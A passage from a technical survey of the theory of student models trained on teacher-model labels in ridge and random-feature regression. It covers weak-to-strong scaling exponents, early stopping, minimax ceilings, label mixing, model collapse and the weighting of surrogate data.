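Take α = 2 and r = 1, with constant label noise. The teacher has n^0.3 features and no effective penalty, so z_t = 0.3. The student has n features, n teacher-labelled inputs and the penalty λ_s = n^0.6, which gives z_s = (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2. The scaling laws then give these exponents:

| Source of error | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Missed signal | 1.2 | 0.8 |
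| The model's own random features | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Label noise | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The teacher's feature error, in directions the student fits | – | 0.9 |

The teacher's exponent is 0.6, set by its random features. The student's exponent is 0.8, which is the best any ridge model can reach in this setting. It is set equally by missed signal and label noise, and the student's other three terms have exponents of 1.4 or more.

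At a million true labels, the teacher has about 63 features and the student resolves about 16 directions. With a noise variance of 0.1, the full error formula gives about 0.00074 for the teacher and 0.00008 for the student.

The student's exponent improves on the teacher's at any width above n^0.4 and reaches 0.8 at widths of n^0.6 or more, so the student does not need all n features. Similarly, n^0.4 inputs are enough, rather than n, if the penalty is adjusted to keep z_s at 0.2.

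This teacher is limited by its width, not by bad tuning like the overfitting teachers of the previous section. With n^0.3 features, its exponent is at most 0.6 for any penalty. The next table shows the exponents of teachers of several widths, each with its best penalty, alongside the best exponent a much wider student can reach.

| Teacher's width | Teacher's exponent | Best student's exponent |
|---|---|---|
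| n^0.1 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| n^0.2 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| n^0.3 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| n^0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| n^0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

For the narrowest teachers, the student's exponent is 10/7 of the teacher's, and the balance between missed signal and inherited feature error limits it to that value. Once the teacher's width reaches n^0.28, label noise keeps the student's exponent at 0.8. The student's advantage also depends on how easy the target is. The factor is 10/7 when r is at least 1, but it falls to 1.25 at r = 3/4 and to 1 (no gain) at r = 1/2.

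### Noiseless labels

Wu, Chen and colleagues point out that, unlike gains from lower variance, this gain remains even when the teacher's labels have no noise. In the worked example, the teacher's exponent stays at 0.6, while a student with z_s = 3/14 reaches an exponent of 6/7, or about 0.86.

Their corollary lists the same conditions at every noise level, but the proof uses the conditions on label noise only to keep the noise below the teacher's error. Without noise, those conditions are unnecessary, and much wider teachers meet the remaining ones. For α = 2 and r = 1, the limit on the teacher's width rises from n^0.6 to n^3. A ridgeless teacher with n² features has an exponent of 3, and by the scaling laws a sufficiently wide student with n inputs can reach 3.2.

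In the noiseless power-law simulations, two of the three students had steeper error curves than their teacher, and all three slopes closely matched the predictions. This agreement matters because the proof linking the formula to actual errors does not cover these cases. In the example with a million labels, the proof would allow a gap of about 0.13 between the formula and the actual error, ignoring constants, while the teacher's error is below 0.001.

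### Why unlimited resources remove the gain

Wu, Chen and colleagues find that the gain vanishes in two limits. One is when both models have unlimited width, because the teacher then has no feature error for a student to remove.

In the other limit, the student has unlimited teacher-labelled inputs and its penalty stays at a fixed power of n, so its width alone determines the cut-off. The student would have to be both wider than its teacher, to keep its own feature error down, and narrower, to resolve fewer directions, which is impossible.

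A penalty that grows in proportion to the number of inputs preserves the gain, as in the 100-feature example above.

Zeinalpour and Najafi study a noiseless random-feature model with finitely many input dimensions. They show that a student trained without a penalty reproduces the teacher exactly if its width and its number of training inputs both exceed the input dimension. The student can improve on the teacher only if at least one of them does not. If there are fewer inputs than features, it improves only within a bounded range of sample sizes, so adding inputs eventually removes the improvement. If there are fewer features than inputs, the student's width must exceed a threshold, and adding inputs then helps.

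### Stopping early instead of adding a penalty

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues had obtained large gains from width with a different kind of regularisation, early stopping, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (2025), a year before Wu, Chen and colleagues. Their teacher has M random features and trains on the whole population, so its only error comes from its limited width. The student is infinitely wide and has unlimited teacher-labelled inputs. It starts from zero and follows gradient flow until time t.

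At that time the student has learned a fraction

1 − exp(−eigenvalue × t)

of the teacher's coefficient in each direction. Since strong directions come first, a well-chosen stopping time falls after it has learned the target and before it picks up the teacher's error. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up as a copy of its teacher.

Medvedev and colleagues express the gain as a power of the teacher's error. If the teacher's error falls as M^(−g), where M is the teacher's width, and the student's error is on the order of the teacher's error to the power s, then the student's error falls as M^(−s·g). The student's exponent is therefore better than the teacher's when s is above 1.

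Their first theorem concerns networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged). The inputs lie uniformly on a sphere in d dimensions, and the target is an even polynomial of degree at most k. If M is at least of order d^(2k), then with high probability

student's error ≤ C · (teacher's error) · (log² M + log²(teacher's error)) / √M,

where C depends on d and k. The student's exponent in M is therefore higher than the teacher's by at least 1/2, apart from logarithms.

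Turning this into a power also requires knowing how fast the teacher can improve. For d above 200, Medvedev and colleagues show that the teacher's error falls no faster than M^(−1.02), which gives the student a power of at least 1.49. This step assumes Gaussian universality, meaning that the errors would be the same if the random features were Gaussian with the same covariance.

The required widths are very large. With d = 200 and a target of degree 2, d^(2k) is 1.6 billion. Simulations with d = 32, a linear target and teachers of only 16 to 256 units gave a fitted power of 1.85, which suggests that the theorem understates the gain.

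The second theorem gives a power of 2 without the universality assumption. It applies to linear features of Gaussian inputs with k strong directions of variance 1 and M^(3/2) weak directions of variance 1/M. The target depends only on the strong directions. Up to logarithmic factors, the teacher's error falls as M^(−1/2) and the student's as 1/M. Simulations gave a fitted power of 2.03. However, the inputs gain new weak directions as the teacher gets wider, so this is not a scaling law for one fixed problem.

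If the number of weak directions grows even faster, as the square of M, the teacher's error stops falling. Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error is then at most 100 times the square of the teacher's. For example, if the teacher's error levels off at 0.001, the student's is at most 0.0001. Both exponents are zero, so the student improves only the constant.

### Why the gain is at most quadratic

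No stopping time can give a power above 2. Suppose the target has energy 1 and the optimally trained teacher has error L. The teacher's function then has energy 1 − L, by Pythagoras's theorem. The student only shrinks the teacher's coefficients, so its energy is at most 1 − L too. A function with so little energy must differ from the target by at least

(1 − √(1 − L))² ≥ L²/4.

A finer geometric argument by Medvedev and colleagues raises the bound to (3/4)·L². Under their exact bound, a student's error cannot fall below about 0.009 if its teacher's error is 0.1, or below 0.65 if its teacher has barely learned anything and has an error of 0.9. The bound holds for any activation function, width and stopping time. A chain of students, each trained on the one before, is still subject to the weaker bound of L²/4.

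Medvedev and colleagues conclude that the student's error can tend to zero only if the teacher's does. Their argument holds only when scaling down the teacher's predictions would not reduce its error. A teacher that has fitted label noise has too much energy, so scaling down its predictions would reduce its error. The quadratic limit therefore applies to error from limited width but not to error from label noise. This is consistent with the previous section, where the students of overfitting teachers reached the minimax exponent although their teachers' error never fell.

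### Ridge penalties and early stopping compared

Early stopping can remove more of the feature error than a ridge penalty. A penalty strong enough to suppress the weak directions also shrinks the strong ones noticeably, whereas with early stopping the unlearned part of a strong direction shrinks exponentially over time. The best ridge student for the 100-feature teacher above had an error of 0.0000088. Oliveira and Paquette's formula gives an error of about 0.0000001 at the best stopping time, which is less than twice the square of the teacher's error.

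The next table lists the powers, ignoring logarithms. The last row is the noiseless case for narrow teachers, with α = 2 and r ≥ 1.

| Result | Student's regularisation | Teacher's error | Student's error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medvedev and colleagues, ReLU units | Early stopping | M^(−1.02) at the fastest | Smaller by at least √M | At least 1.49 |
| Medvedev and colleagues, linear features | Early stopping | M^(−1/2) | M^(−1) | 2 |
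| Oliveira and Paquette, single-degree target | Early stopping | d^k/M | (d^k/M)² | 2 |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues | Ridge penalty | M^(−2) | M^(−20/7) | 10/7 |

The papers differ in their assumptions as well as their regularisation. Medvedev and colleagues give the teacher unlimited noiseless data and place the target entirely in the strongest directions. Wu, Chen and colleagues allow a finite, noisy dataset and a target with some energy in every direction, so their students must also balance the error they inherit from the teacher against the signal they miss in many weaker directions. With their stronger assumptions, Medvedev and colleagues prove their two main bounds, the factor of √M and the power of 2, for actual errors, whereas the power of 10/7 follows from a formula whose accuracy in this range is supported by simulations, not a proof.

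Oliveira and Paquette's result in the third row improves on the power of 1.49 for ReLU units, again assuming that the features behave like Gaussian ones. Their target contains a single polynomial degree k, and the teacher's width M is a fixed power of the input dimension d. For a target of degree 2 and M = d³, the teacher's error is of order 1/d and the student's is of order 1/d². The stopping time need not be exact, but any student that trains long enough to learn directions near the edge of the teacher's capacity reproduces the teacher's errors.

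Targets that mix degrees are harder, because the student learns each degree at a different time. Oliveira and Paquette add a small degree-4 part to a degree-2 target. With M = d⁵, the teacher can learn both parts, but by the time the student has learned degree 4, it has also copied some of the teacher's error there, and the power is only 5/3. With M = d³, the teacher is too narrow to learn the degree-4 part, which has energy of order 1/d. The teacher and student then both have error of order 1/d, because the student cannot recover a part of the target that is missing from its labels, whenever training stops.

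## The ceiling set by the true labels

In the examples with noisy labels, the best students reached the same exponent as a well-tuned ridge model trained on the teacher's n training labels. That exponent was 1/3 for the hard target (r = 1/8) and 0.8 for the easier one (r = 1). The n labels are the only information about the target that the procedure uses, so they limit its accuracy however many models come after the teacher.

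### A lower bound for teacher and student together

A student's weights depend on the true labels through the teacher. Teacher and student together are therefore one procedure that turns n labelled samples into a prediction function, and any lower bound that holds for all such procedures also holds for the student. The classical bound comes from Caponnetto and De Vito (2007). Wu, Bartlett and colleagues restate it for any measurable map from the n samples to a set of weights. With a noise variance of 1, the error on the worst target with given α and r falls no faster than

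n^(−2αr/(1 + 2αr)).

Weak-to-strong training also uses fresh inputs and random features, which this statement leaves out, but neither lets the student beat the bound. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues take their version of the bound from *On the Optimality of Misspecified Spectral Algorithms* (Zhang, Li and Lin, 2023), which proves it by fixing the distribution of the inputs and varying only the target. The bound therefore holds even when that distribution is known exactly, which is all that unlimited fresh inputs could reveal. Random features don't help either, because averaging the predictions over the random draws gives a deterministic procedure whose expected error is no larger.

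A simplified argument shows where the exponent comes from. Take targets that consist of the K directions after direction K, each with energy K^(−(1+2αr)) and a coefficient of unknown sign. From n labels with noise variance σ², a learner can estimate a coefficient only to within a squared error of about σ²/n. If the energy of each direction is no larger than that, any learner will get a fixed fraction of the signs wrong, and its error will be about

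K · K^(−(1+2αr)) = K^(−2αr).

This error is largest when K = (n/σ²)^(1/(1+2αr)), the smallest K for which the signs remain hidden from the learner. Substituting this value into the error gives the minimax exponent. For α = 2, r = 1/8, a noise variance of 1 and a million labels, K is 10,000, each direction has an energy of one millionth, and the error is of order 0.01. The learner can use fresh inputs to identify which 10,000 directions matter, but cannot determine the sign of any coefficient from them.

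Ridge regression attains the bound for r up to 1. For some very hard targets, earlier proofs required the target function to be bounded. Zhang and colleagues removed that condition for several common families of kernels. This matters for the worked example, because α = 2 and r = 1/8 lie in the range that the earlier proofs missed.

### Where the bound does not apply

The bound concerns the worst target in a class, so the error on any single target can be lower. For example, a model that starts from the right answer has no error. The ideal teacher for ridge students exceeded the minimax exponent for this reason. A pretrained student is a more realistic exception, because it has information from other data. In a linear model, this information would take the form of better features, and a target that is easier to express in those features has a higher ceiling.

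The bound also assumes that the noise does not shrink as n grows. If its variance falls as n^(−v), the argument about signs gives the exponent (1 + v)·2αr/(1 + 2αr). The exponent increases with v until v = 2αr, where it reaches 2αr, the ceiling for noiseless labels. This ceiling exists because some combination of the first n + 1 directions is zero at all n inputs. The labels therefore don't depend on its sign, and the error on the worst target is at least about n^(−2αr). For r up to 1, v = 2αr is also the slowest noise decay that Ildiz and colleagues allow in their scaling analysis.

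*Optimal Rates and Saturation for Noiseless Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) proves an upper bound for ridge regression without noise that also stops improving at r = 1. For r of at least 1/2, the bound also covers the ridgeless fit. For α = 2 and r = 1, the noiseless ceiling is 4, so the wide student of the previous section, with an exponent of 3.2, was still below it. The quadratic limit of Medvedev and colleagues is a separate restriction that depends on the teacher's error, not on the number of labels.

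### The best student and the best teacher have the same exponent

For ridge regression at both stages and constant noise, Wu, Chen and colleagues maximise the student's exponent over all widths, penalties and sample sizes. The result is

2α·min(r,1) / (1 + 2α·min(r,1)),

which is also the best exponent of a teacher. Two ridge filters in a row face the same trade-off between missed signal and noise as a single ridge model, so no ridge student can improve on the exponent of a well-tuned teacher. A student can reach the best exponent by filtering the labels of an overfitting teacher or by copying a well-tuned one closely enough.

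A well-tuned teacher is still useful, because its labels contain much less noise than the true ones. In the worked example, the teacher resolves n^(2/3) directions, and a wide ridgeless student needs only n^(2/3) inputs to match the teacher's exponent of 1/3. The student's error then falls as n_s^(−1/2) in its own number of inputs, n_s, whereas training on n_s noisy true labels would give at best n_s^(−1/3). The ceiling still holds, because training the teacher took n_s^(3/2) true labels.

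The constants reduce this advantage but do not remove it. With a noise variance of 0.1, the best-tuned teacher trained on a million true labels has an error of 0.012. By the full error formula, a ridgeless student trained on 10,000 of that teacher's labels has an error of about 0.035, compared with 0.062 for the best ridge model trained on 10,000 true labels.

The teacher can also make up for a student's lack of features. With α = 2 and r = 1, a model with n^0.4 features trained directly on n true labels has an exponent of at most 0.7, because keeping the noise out means ignoring some directions, which increases the error from its random features. A ridgeless student of the same width can reach 0.8 if a wide, well-tuned teacher labels enough inputs for it. The teacher has already removed the noise, so the student can use all its features. At a million true labels, n^0.4 is about 250 features,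 while direct training needs about 4,000 for the same exponent.

### Targets easier than r = 1

For r above 1, saturation keeps the best ridge exponent below the minimax exponent. Li and Zhang prove the saturation limit for every fixed non-zero target with r of at least 1, so unlike the minimax bound, it holds even for favourable targets.

A second ridge stage does not improve the exponent either, because it adds its own shrinkage to the teacher's. If teacher and student each shrink the strongest coefficient by 1 per cent, the student's coefficient is about 2 per cent too small, and its squared error in that direction is about four times the teacher's. With α = 2 and r = 2, the best exponent is 4/5 with either one or two ridge stages, below the minimax exponent of 8/9.

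This limit comes from training the student with ridge regression, and gradient descent can avoid it. Suppose a wide teacher in the same example resolves n^(2/9) directions. Label noise sets its exponent at 7/9, while its shrinkage of the strong directions adds an error of only n^(−8/9). A wide student then trains on unlimited teacher-labelled inputs by gradient descent and stops once it has learned about n^(1/9) directions. The error from the signal it misses and the error from the noise it learns from the teacher both fall as n^(−8/9). The student therefore reaches the minimax exponent of 8/9, although no ridge model trained on the true labels can do better than 4/5.

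### Students that also see the true labels

A ridge student can get past saturation if it sees the true labels as well. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, study a student that has the same inputs, features and penalty as its teacher and trains on the mixed labels

(1 − ξ)·(true labels) + ξ·(teacher's predictions).

The weight ξ can be any real number, including a negative one. In a direction where ridge regression recovers a fraction f of its labels' signal, the student recovers

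(1 − ξ)·f + ξ·f².

With ξ = 0 the student is identical to the teacher, and with ξ = 1 it trains only on the teacher's predictions. If the teacher misses a fraction g = 1 − f of a coefficient, the student misses (1 + ξ)g − ξg². At ξ = −1 this equals g², so where the teacher misses 1 per cent of a coefficient, the student misses 0.01 per cent.

The labels at ξ = −1 are the true labels plus the teacher's residuals, which are the true labels minus the teacher's predictions. Training on them gives the same result as fitting a second ridge model to the residuals and adding it to the first. Statisticians call this iterated ridge regression. *Generalization Error Curves for Analytic Spectral Algorithms under Power-law Decay* (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2024) credits Rosasco and colleagues with introducing it to avoid the saturation of ordinary ridge regression.

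To find the new exponent, note that the missed energy in the resolved directions is now about

μ⁴ · Σ k^(2α(2−r) − 1), summed over k up to n^z.

The terms near the cut-off dominate for r below 2, where the corresponding threshold for ordinary ridge regression was 1. The bias exponent becomes 2α·min(r,2)·z. The variance exponent remains 1 − z, because the student responds to noise at most twice as strongly as the teacher in any direction. The best exponent is therefore

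2α·min(r,2) / (1 + 2α·min(r,2)).

For α = 2 and r = 2, this exponent is 8/9, up from 4/5. It equals the minimax exponent, apart from a logarithmic factor that arises at exactly r = 2.

The literature on iterated ridge regression confirms this result. Li, Gan and colleagues prove that p rounds of ridge regression have an exponent of at most 2αp/(1 + 2αp) for every fixed non-zero target with r of at least p, and that the right penalty attains it. For α = 2 the limits are 4/5 for one round, 8/9 for two and 12/13 for three. Their theorem also gives the leading constant in the error, so one can compare the methods at finite sample sizes. The next table does this for α = 2, r = 2 and a noise variance of 0.1, with every penalty at its best value and errors in millionths of a unit:

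| Method | Exponent | Error at n = 10,000 | Error at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression on true labels | 4/5 | 132 | 3.4 |
| Ridge student of a ridge teacher, unlimited fresh inputs | 4/5 | 119 | 3.1 |
| Student on mixed labels with ξ = −1 | 8/9 | 59 | 1.1 |

With either 10,000 or a million labels, the student trained only on the teacher's labels lowers the error by about a tenth. The student trained on mixed labels lowers it by a factor of 2.2 at 10,000 labels and 3.2 at a million. This factor grows slowly because the two exponents differ by only 4/45.

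### Choosing the mixing weight

Dang and colleagues prove that the student with the best ξ is strictly more accurate than its teacher at any penalty where a small change in the penalty would change the teacher's error. The theorem makes no assumption about the distribution of the data. It relies on an identity for ridge regression:

f − f² = −λ · (rate of change of f with λ).

The left side is the difference between the teacher and a student trained on its predictions alone. Changing ξ therefore moves the student's predictions in the same direction as a small change in the penalty would. If the teacher's error R(λ) has a slope R′(λ), a step of the right sign lowers it. The best weight and the resulting reduction in error are

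ξ = −λR′/(2D), reduction = λ²R′²/(4D),

where D is the mean squared difference between the predictions of the teacher and the student with ξ = 1. The best weight is negative when the teacher's penalty is too large and positive when it is too small.

The paper proves nothing about exponents. Its asymptotic formulas assume that the number of features grows in proportion to the number of samples and that the eigenvalues stay between fixed limits, so the errors converge to constants. Combining its mixing rule with the results of Li and colleagues shows what happens under power laws.

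If the teacher's penalty is too large, the exponent can improve substantially for easy targets. With α = 2 and r = 2, a teacher that resolves only n^(1/9) directions has an exponent of 4/9. At ξ = −1, the student's exponent is 8/9. A student trained only on the teacher's labels cannot achieve this improvement. For r up to 1, mixing does not change the exponent, because most of the missed energy is near or beyond the cut-off, where cancelling the first-order shrinkage has little effect.

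If the penalty is too small, noise dominates and mixing improves only the constant. For α = 2 the best weight tends to 2, which means doubling the teacher's predictions and subtracting the true labels. This halves the teacher's error. The exponent stays the same because the student uses the same penalty as the teacher, so it resolves about as many directions.

At the teacher's best penalty the slope is zero, the best ξ is 0, and mixing gains nothing. Mixing at some other penalty can still do better than the best ridge model. Dang and colleagues show that this is the case whenever

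D < λ²R″/2

at the best penalty, where R″ measures how sharply the error curve bends there. Under the power-law formulas with α = 2, this condition holds for large n if r is above 1/4. The worked example, with r = 1/8, does not meet it. In the paper's experiments, two of four real datasets met the condition, and mixing beat the best ridge model on exactly those two.

Access to the true labels also makes tuning easier. Dang and colleagues estimate the best ξ from the training data, without held-out labels or repeated fits, and prove that the estimate converges to the right value under their assumptions. This check is not available when the student is trained only on teacher labels.

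Fresh inputs do not help in the one case the paper works out, in which the features have equal variance, the target has no preferred direction, and the teacher labels as many fresh inputs as it had true labels. The best mixture of the teacher with a student trained on the fresh inputs has a limiting error at least as large as that of the student trained on the original inputs. The paper does not determine what happens when fresh inputs greatly outnumber true labels.

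### More than one round of mixing

Dang and colleagues consider two ways of repeating the procedure. In the recursive version, each round mixes the previous round's labels with the predictions of a model trained on them. The error never rises between rounds if each round uses the best ξ. In the anchored version, each round mixes the original true labels with the latest predictions, and the error can rise.

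The recursive version looks safer, but it cannot move saturation beyond r = 2. After several rounds with weights ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on, the student recovers the fraction

(1 − g)·(1 − ξ₁g)·(1 − ξ₂g)···

of a coefficient. To cancel the error terms in both g and g², the weights would have to add up to −1 while their squares also added up to −1, which is impossible for real numbers. Anchored mixing does not have this restriction. With ξ = −1/2 in the first round and ξ = −2 in the second, the student misses only g³, the same as after three rounds of iterated ridge regression. For α = 2 and r = 3 it can then reach an exponent of 12/13, again equal to the minimax exponent apart from a logarithmic factor. The first of these two weights is generally not the best one for its own round, so choosing each weight greedily would miss this solution.

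## When model-made labels worsen the exponent

Training on a model's labels can also make the scaling law worse. This can happen because the student is badly tuned, because new noise enters the labels before they reach the student, or because the teacher has lost information about the target. Tuning the student better fixes the first problem and part of the second, but not the third.

### Students that fall behind a good teacher

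Take the worked example again (α = 2, r = 1/8) with a wide, well-tuned teacher. It resolves n^(2/3) directions and has an exponent of 1/3. The scaling law of Wu, Chen and colleagues gives these exponents for four students trained on its predictions:

| Student | Directions resolved | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, no penalty, n inputs | n | 0.33 |
| Wide, penalty left at λ = 1, n inputs | n^0.5 | 0.25 |
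| Wide, no penalty, n^0.4 inputs | n^0.4 | 0.20 |
| n^0.4 features, no penalty, n inputs | n^0.4 | 0.20 |

The last three students miss signal that their teacher captured. A student that resolves n^z directions misses energy of order n^(−z/2) here, so it needs z of at least 2/3 to match the teacher's exponent. With all constants set to 1, the teacher needs a million true labels to reach an error of 0.01, while the student with its penalty left at 1 needs 100 million.

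For easier targets, a narrow student can have a smaller exponent than its teacher even if it resolves more directions, because the student's random features add error. With α = 2 and r = 1, a student with n^γ features and no penalty has an exponent of 2γ until γ reaches 0.4, where it matches a well-tuned teacher's 0.8.

In this theory, the student's noise exponents are never smaller than the teacher's, so inherited label noise cannot make the student scale worse than its teacher. A worse exponent can come only from missed signal or from the student's random features, and a larger student with more inputs and a suitable penalty avoids both.

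### New noise at every relabelling

That conclusion depends on the student receiving the teacher's exact predictions. In practice, labels can be noisy, for example if a generative model samples its answers at random instead of giving its average prediction. Fresh noise of constant variance adds the usual variance term of a ridge model, with exponent ν − z_s. This exponent is 0 for the wide, unpenalized student in the table's first row, so its error levels off at the noise floor of an interpolating model instead of falling as n^(−1/3). A penalty that limits the student to n^(2/3) directions restores the exponent of 1/3.

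Repeated relabelling makes the noise accumulate. This is one form of model collapse, the decline in performance when models train on the output of earlier models. *Model Collapse Demystified*, by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, studies it in high-dimensional regression. The first model trains on noisy true labels. It then labels fresh inputs, noise is added to those labels, and the next model trains on them. After G such models, a ridge student trains on the last one's labels.

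The error is simplest to calculate if each of the G models has p features, n > p inputs and no penalty. Each one then recovers its predecessor's coefficients exactly, apart from new random errors, which have an average energy of σ²/(n − p) in every direction. Errors from different generations are independent, so their energies add up. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, give a general formula that covers this chain. In the notation of the earlier sections, with Ω equal to the sum of the squares s_k² divided by n_s, it reads

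student's error = Σ e_k (1 − s_k)²/(1 − Ω) + σ² Ω/(1 − Ω) + G · σ²/(n − p) · Σ w_k.

The first two terms are the error of a ridge model trained on n_s true labels. The last term is the accumulated noise. As before, the weight w_k is s_k² plus the scatter from directions the student cannot resolve. If the student's penalty stays the same, the extra error grows in proportion to the number of generations.

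Here is a numerical case with α = 2, r = 1/2, a noise variance of 0.1, 5,000 features, and 10,000 inputs for every model including the student:

| Earlier models G | Student without a penalty | Penalty tuned for true labels | Penalty re-tuned for G | Cut-off after re-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.0018 | 0.0015 | 32 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.0064 | 0.0037 | 20 |
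| 20 | 2.1 | 0.024 | 0.0089 | 13 |

After 20 generations, the student without a penalty does worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 1.2. The re-tuned student still predicts well because the noise spreads evenly over 5,000 directions and the student learns only about 13 of them. In those 13 or so directions, each generation adds about three times as much noise as the student's own labels do. A factor of two of this comes from the earlier models having only twice as many inputs as features, and a factor of 1.5 comes from scatter.

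None of this changes the exponent if the number of generations is fixed and every generation's dataset grows with n. The accumulated noise then acts like a higher noise variance, and the error of the re-tuned student grows only as G^(2/3). The exponent does get worse if the chain lengthens as the data grow. With G = n^a generations and n inputs for each model, noise in the resolved directions adds up to about n^(z + a − 1). Balancing this against the missed signal gives

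z = (1 − a)/(1 + 2α·min(r,1)), and the exponent (1 − a) · 2α·min(r,1)/(1 + 2α·min(r,1)).

In the example, a chain of n^(1/4) models lowers the best exponent from 2/3 to 1/2. The best penalty λ rises from order n^(1/3) to order n^(1/2), and a student trained with the old penalty has an exponent of 5/12.

If the earlier models' datasets stop growing, the last student's error reaches a plateau, even with unlimited inputs for that student. More inputs average out the noise in the student's own labels but not the errors already in its teacher's coefficients. If no fresh noise is added after the first fit, however, each later model exactly reproduces the one before it, so a chain of 20 is as good as a single teacher.

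### Teachers that leave out rare cases

Labels can also be accurate wherever they exist and still teach too little. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, study this with a lookup table instead of a regression model. Item i turns up with probability proportional to i^(−β), with β > 1, and the learner answers correctly only if it has seen the item before. After T samples it has seen most items with a probability above 1/T, which are roughly the first T^(1/β). The remaining items give it an error of order

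T^(−(1 − 1/β)).

If β equals the energy exponent b = 1 + 2αr, this is the minimax exponent for regression with noisy labels. The exponents match because a regression model can learn a direction whose energy is above about σ²/n, just as the table learns an item whose probability is above 1/T.

Now suppose that the samples come from a model that never produces items beyond rank k. The error becomes

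T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + k^(−(β − 1)),

up to constants. The second term is the probability of the missing items, and it doesn't depend on T. For β = 3/2 and k = 1,000, the plateau is at about 0.03, and the learner reaches it after some 32,000 samples. No one has to cut the tail on purpose for this to happen. A generator that has itself seen only T₀ samples knows about T₀^(1/β) items, so its student's error levels off near T₀^(−(1 − 1/β)), which is the generator's own error.

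In the linear version, the teacher has the true coefficients in its first k directions and zeros in the rest. With α = 2, r = 1/8 and k = 1,000, the dropped energy is about 0.063, and no student trained only on this teacher's labels can have a smaller error. The masked teachers of Ildiz and colleagues did not cause this plateau in error because their cut-off grew in proportion to the student's sample size.

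A generator can also make rare items rarer without dropping them. If its probabilities fall as i^(−β′) with β′ above β, the learner sees only about T^(1/β′) items, and its error falls as T^(−(β − 1)/β′). For β = 3/2 and β′ = 2, the exponent drops from 1/3 to 1/4, so the error keeps falling, but more slowly. Sampling from a language model at a temperature τ below 1 steepens the probabilities in this way, since it turns i^(−β) into i^(−β/τ). *A Tale of Tails* states the condition in its corollary as β′ < β, which would make the exponent larger and appears to be a misprint.

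### Adding true labels

If model-made data only omit items, a small share of true samples is enough to end the plateau. Dohmatob and colleagues prove in *A Tale of Tails* that with a share π of true samples, the error stays on the plateau until T is about k^β/π and then falls as (πT)^(−(1 − 1/β)), which has the original exponent but a worse constant. In the example with k = 1,000, a 2 per cent share ends the plateau at about 1.6 million samples.

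Generated samples can also help when true ones are scarce. With 1,000 true samples, the learner's error is about 0.1 if all constants are 1. Adding 30,000 generated samples lowers it to about 0.06, and more of them barely reduce it further. Generated samples can help because the generator covers 1,000 items, while the learner's true samples cover only about 100.

True labels do not rescue the learner in the same way when the model-made labels are wrong. In a lookup table without errors, the two sources never contradict each other. In regression they do, and least squares compromises between them. If a share q of the labels comes from a wrong linear function, the fit converges to a point a fraction q of the way from the true function to the wrong one. For features of equal variance and many more samples than features, *Strong Model Collapse* gives the error as

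σ² p/n + q²c²,

where n is now the total number of samples and c² is the mean squared difference between the two functions. For any fixed q the second term stays, so the exponent eventually becomes 0. This is what the paper calls strong model collapse. Its 2024 version gives 1 per cent as an example of a share that can cause it, and the abstract of the published version, by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), lowers this to 1 in 1,000.

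The result applies in the limit of unlimited data, and the plateau can be very low. If σ² and c² are both 1, a share of 1 per cent gives a plateau of 0.0001, which matters only once there are about 10,000 samples per feature. With a share of 1 in 1,000, that number rises to a million.

Students of overfitting teachers can reach the minimax exponent even though they train only on model-made labels (q = 1) and their teacher's error never falls. They can avoid the plateau because of where the teacher's errors lie. In the general formula, a ridge student multiplies the mismatch in direction k by s_k². If the wrong function stays fixed while the data grow, a student that learns more of the target also learns more of the mismatch. An overfitting teacher's errors instead move into ever weaker directions as n grows, and a suitable penalty keeps most of them out of the student. The strong model collapse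 result therefore applies to systematic errors that stay fixed as the data grow, not to every teacher whose error fails to fall.

One possible remedy is to mix in true labels repeatedly. In each round, a new model trains on a share q of labels from the previous model and a share 1 − q of true labels. A systematic error is multiplied by q² each round, and Dohmatob and colleagues find that the error approaches σ²(p/n)/(1 − q²), which restores the exponent. With q = 1/2, the limit is 1.33·σ²p/n, lower than the 2·σ²p/n from fitting one round's true labels alone. In their experiments, however, repeated mixing did worse than training on the true labels alone.

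A likely reason is that the formula treats each round's true labels as new. If every round reuses the same true labels, their noise does not average out, and the model-made labels add fresh noise. In this case, a direct calculation for q = 1/2 gives 2.67·σ²p/n. The apparent gain over true labels came from using more true labels.

### Weighting the two sources

A fixed share of wrong labels causes a plateau partly because ordinary least squares trusts every label equally. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, give the surrogate data, meaning data from a cheaper source, an adjustable total weight w. Their simplest example is the estimation of a mean in p dimensions with unit noise. With n real samples, m surrogate samples and a squared distance R between the two true means, the error is

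w²R + p·( w²/m + (1 − w)²/n ).

The best weight is (p/n)/(R + p/m + p/n), and it lowers the error to

(p/n) · (R + p/m)/(R + p/m + p/n).

The last factor is always below 1, so even badly biased surrogate data help a little if weighted correctly. The gain shrinks as real data accumulate. With p = 100, R = 0.1 and unlimited surrogate data, the best weight on the surrogate data at 1,000 real samples is 1/2, which halves the error from 0.1 to 0.05. At 100,000 real samples, the best weight is about 0.01 and reduces the error by about 1%. Pooling the data without weights would give an error of 0.1 in both cases, because the surrogate samples would vastly outnumber the real ones.

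*Strong Model Collapse* presents weighting as a failed remedy because the best weight tends to zero. Jain and colleagues agree on that limit. Any fixed positive weight w leaves a plateau of w²R, which can be avoided only by phasing out the surrogate data. But they focus on the error at a given sample size, where the best weight can be far from zero, and find that a validation set of real data is enough to choose a nearly optimal weight.

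They also prove a version for power laws. For a suitably tuned penalty, the error is at most

w²R + C·[ (1 − w)²σ²/n + w²σ_s²/m ]^g,

where σ_s² is the noise variance of the surrogate labels. In the notation used here, g is 2α·min(r,1)/(1 + 2α·min(r,1)), the exponent of tuned ridge regression on true labels. For α = 2 and r below 5/8, some targets have a matching lower bound. If the surrogate source has a fixed bias, the best weight again tends to zero, and the exponent is the same as without surrogate data.

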